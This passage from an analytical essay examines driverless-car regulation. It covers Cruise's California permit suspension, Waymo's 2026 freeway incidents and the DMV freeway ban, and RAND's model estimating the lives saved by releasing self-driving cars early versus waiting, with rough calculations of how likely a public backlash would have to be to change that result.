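California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and the company stopped driving on public roads nationwide. A California State Assembly paper says Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

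A Cruise driverless car dragging someone along a street was bound to be a major story because it was both very rare and horrifying. The car's error also gave regulators a good reason to suspend the service until Cruise had fixed it. But a software update can't fix a company's failure to tell regulators what happened, and regulators rely on companies for much of what they know about a crash. Waymo kept its permits in the same city, even though the public there had seen the same news.

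This suggests that the suspension was so damaging mainly because of Cruise's conduct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the dragging and the incomplete disclosure were part of the same case. A company that made an equally bad error but reported it fully might also have lost its permits, though probably for less time.

### Waymo on freeways, 2026

Waymo's freeway problems began with several incidents in which nobody was reported hurt. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo stopped driving on freeways that month and resumed at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In between, it issued a recall and updated the software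 to handle road closures better.

The problem came back in the autumn, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. A video of that encounter spread widely.

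On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway service in all five areas that had it, out of the 13 where it operates: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

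To get its freeway permission back, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable. Waymo said it was working with the department, and it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Fear of rare accidents is a poor explanation for the ban, because the DMV was acting on a recurring problem. Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but its June recall report had described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones.

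The kind of error mattered more. Construction zones contain workers on foot, and three cars made the same mistake at one site, as you would expect from a fault in shared software. Waymo's record on city streets couldn't reassure the department about this, because the published comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. A low overall crash rate also wouldn't prove that the cars can handle a closed lane. The department could conclude that the first fix had failed without waiting for a worker to be killed.

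Publicity may still have influenced the decision. The highway patrol incident was one of the DMV's reasons, and the video made that incident hard to ignore. But Route 101 alone would have shown that the construction problem had returned, so the DMV might well have acted without the video.

Waymo's conduct does not seem to have been the main issue, since it had paused the service in May and issued a recall. It lost access to only one type of road, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service. Waymo's greater openness may explain the difference, but it must also have helped that there was no victim.

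The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, so Waymo chose to stop freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Similar software in those cars might have had the same fault. Waymo may also have worried that a freeway crash elsewhere would hurt its reputation while California was investigating. People in those cities lost a service that they may have been willing to use.

### Growth and its other limits

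Waymo has grown despite these setbacks. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that, when the state approved the expansion, the company was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, or about 230,000 a week. About a year later, in November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

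Those counts cover different places, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Nor do they measure how many rides Waymo would have given if nobody had been afraid. Even half a million rides a week is only about one for every 700 Americans, so Waymo can keep growing for years without persuading the most fearful.

Permits slow that growth even when there has been no crash. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion into areas including San Diego and Sacramento on 21 November 2025. To carry passengers there, Waymo also asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo applied on 28 January 2026 and received approval on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026). In the illustrative adoption model, a permanent 25% cut in outside influence would cause a delay of the same length.

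Cost also limits the speed of adoption. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up, and few companies can afford such losses while they wait for a market to develop. According to the Assembly paper, 36 companies hold California permits to test with a human driver, down from a peak of 58. The paper doesn't give reasons for the decline. Waymo was the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars.

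Opposition over jobs can keep vehicles off the road before they have any accident record. California's rules have prohibited driverless heavy trucks, partly because of pressure from organised labour, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Labour groups also backed several bills to restrict or ban these vehicles, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one. In December 2025 the DMV finished another round of public comment on rules that would allow the trucks.

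### RAND's case for releasing cars early

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, gives the best-known estimate of how many deaths a delay could cause. It compares releasing driverless cars to consumers once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, across all the conditions the report examined, waiting saved about as many lives at best, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

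The benefit of releasing self-driving cars early takes time to build up. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* summarises the results as thousands of deaths prevented over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two of the 500 futures the researchers examined.

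| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, self-driving cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before anyone can buy one in the late-release scenario. They are also on the road for 20 more years. Those advantages outweigh the slower uptake and the deaths that the cars fail to prevent at first, so early release saves 520,000 more lives by 2070.

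The model behind these numbers, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), calculates deaths each year with and without driverless cars. The user chooses how fast the cars spread, how quickly they improve, how much people drive and how safe human drivers become. A user can enter a slower adoption curve to represent fear, but the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or whether a crash would slow adoption.

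The case for early release depends heavily on the idea that self-driving cars improve by driving a lot on public roads. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could get much safer quickly without wide deployment. Waymo's record casts some doubt on this. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 271 million miles, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles Americans drive in a year.

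That suggests a company can pass the 75% mark with a small fleet, at least for injuries on city streets. But it took Waymo well over a decade, and the equivalent figure for deaths is still unknown. Waiting for 75% may lead to fewer additional deaths than in RAND's larger estimates, because the cars have already reached 75% by one measure. Waiting for every company to reach it on every type of road could still take a very long time.

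RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. The research was peer reviewed, and RAND says neither the spouse nor those companies influenced it. The assumptions about adoption and learning are a better reason for caution than the family connection.

### How a backlash could change the result

Bonnefon worries that slightly safer cars would still have many accidents, and a rough calculation shows how many deaths that could mean. Suppose driverless cars drove 1% of American miles. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers would cause about 363 deaths over that distance. Cars that were 10% safer would cause about 327 deaths, nearly one a day, and save about 36 people whom nobody could identify. Cars that were 90% safer would cause about 36 deaths and save about 327 people.

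If people judge driverless cars one crash at a time, as Koopman expects, an early release would create nine times as many chances for a backlash per mile. It might also attract few passengers, since only 11% of the Americans surveyed by Shariff and colleagues would ride in a car that was just 10% safer. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", potentially causing the greatest loss of life of all.

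RAND's two scenarios can show how likely a backlash would have to be to make waiting the better choice. Suppose early release has a probability *p* of causing a backlash that keeps driverless cars off American roads until after 2070. Ignoring any lives saved before the backlash, early release would save 1.1 million × (1 − *p*) lives on average. Waiting would save 580,000 if it carried no such risk. The two are equal when *p* is about 47%, so early release would save more lives on average if the probability were lower than that.

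A shorter ban would have to be even more likely for early release to be worse than waiting. If the cars came back in 2040, as safe and as popular as in RAND's waiting scenario, early release would do no worse than waiting. If they came back in 2050, they would have 20 years on the road by 2070 instead of 30. If use grows linearly, total lives saved grow with the square of the time, so the cars would save about (20/30)² × 580,000, or 260,000, lives. Early release would then be worse only if the chance of a backlash was above about 62%.

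| Backlash keeps the cars off the road until | Lives saved by 2070 if it happens | Early release is worse if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| after 2070 | 0 | 47% |
| 2050 | about 260,000 | 62% |
| 2040 | 580,000 | never worse |

These calculations are rough and could be biased in either direction. They may favor early release, because a ban could leave people distrustful after the cars return or stop companies from improving them. But they also assume that cars released late never face a backlash, which favors waiting. If waiting carried a 20% chance of a ban until after 2070, the break-even chance for early release would rise from 47% to 58%.

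If the weaker claim is right, waiting for safer cars would reduce fear and make a backlash less likely, though not in proportion to the fall in danger. If the stronger claim is right, near-perfect cars would cause more fear than mediocre ones, so waiting would lead to more deaths without increasing public acceptance.

A backlash might also slow adoption without stopping it. In RAND's example, it would have to cut the number of lives saved by 47% to cancel the advantage of early release. Use of the cars would have to fall by nearly half throughout the period, a much larger drop than a few months of bad publicity would cause.

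The cases so far make an industry-wide ban look unlikely. Arizona stopped Uber and California stopped Cruise, but Waymo kept growing after both. Waymo's own ban applies only to freeways. However, in none of these cases had a car with nobody at the wheel clearly caused a death. Officials might react differently to such a death, especially if several companies used the same technology.

Kalra thought the right policy probably lay between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for near perfection. California's permits make one such policy possible, because the state can allow the cars on city streets while keeping them off freeways. This gives up some of the benefit of a full release, but a failure on one type of road doesn't have to end service on all the others. It also lets regulators ask for evidence about each type of road instead of relying on a single average.
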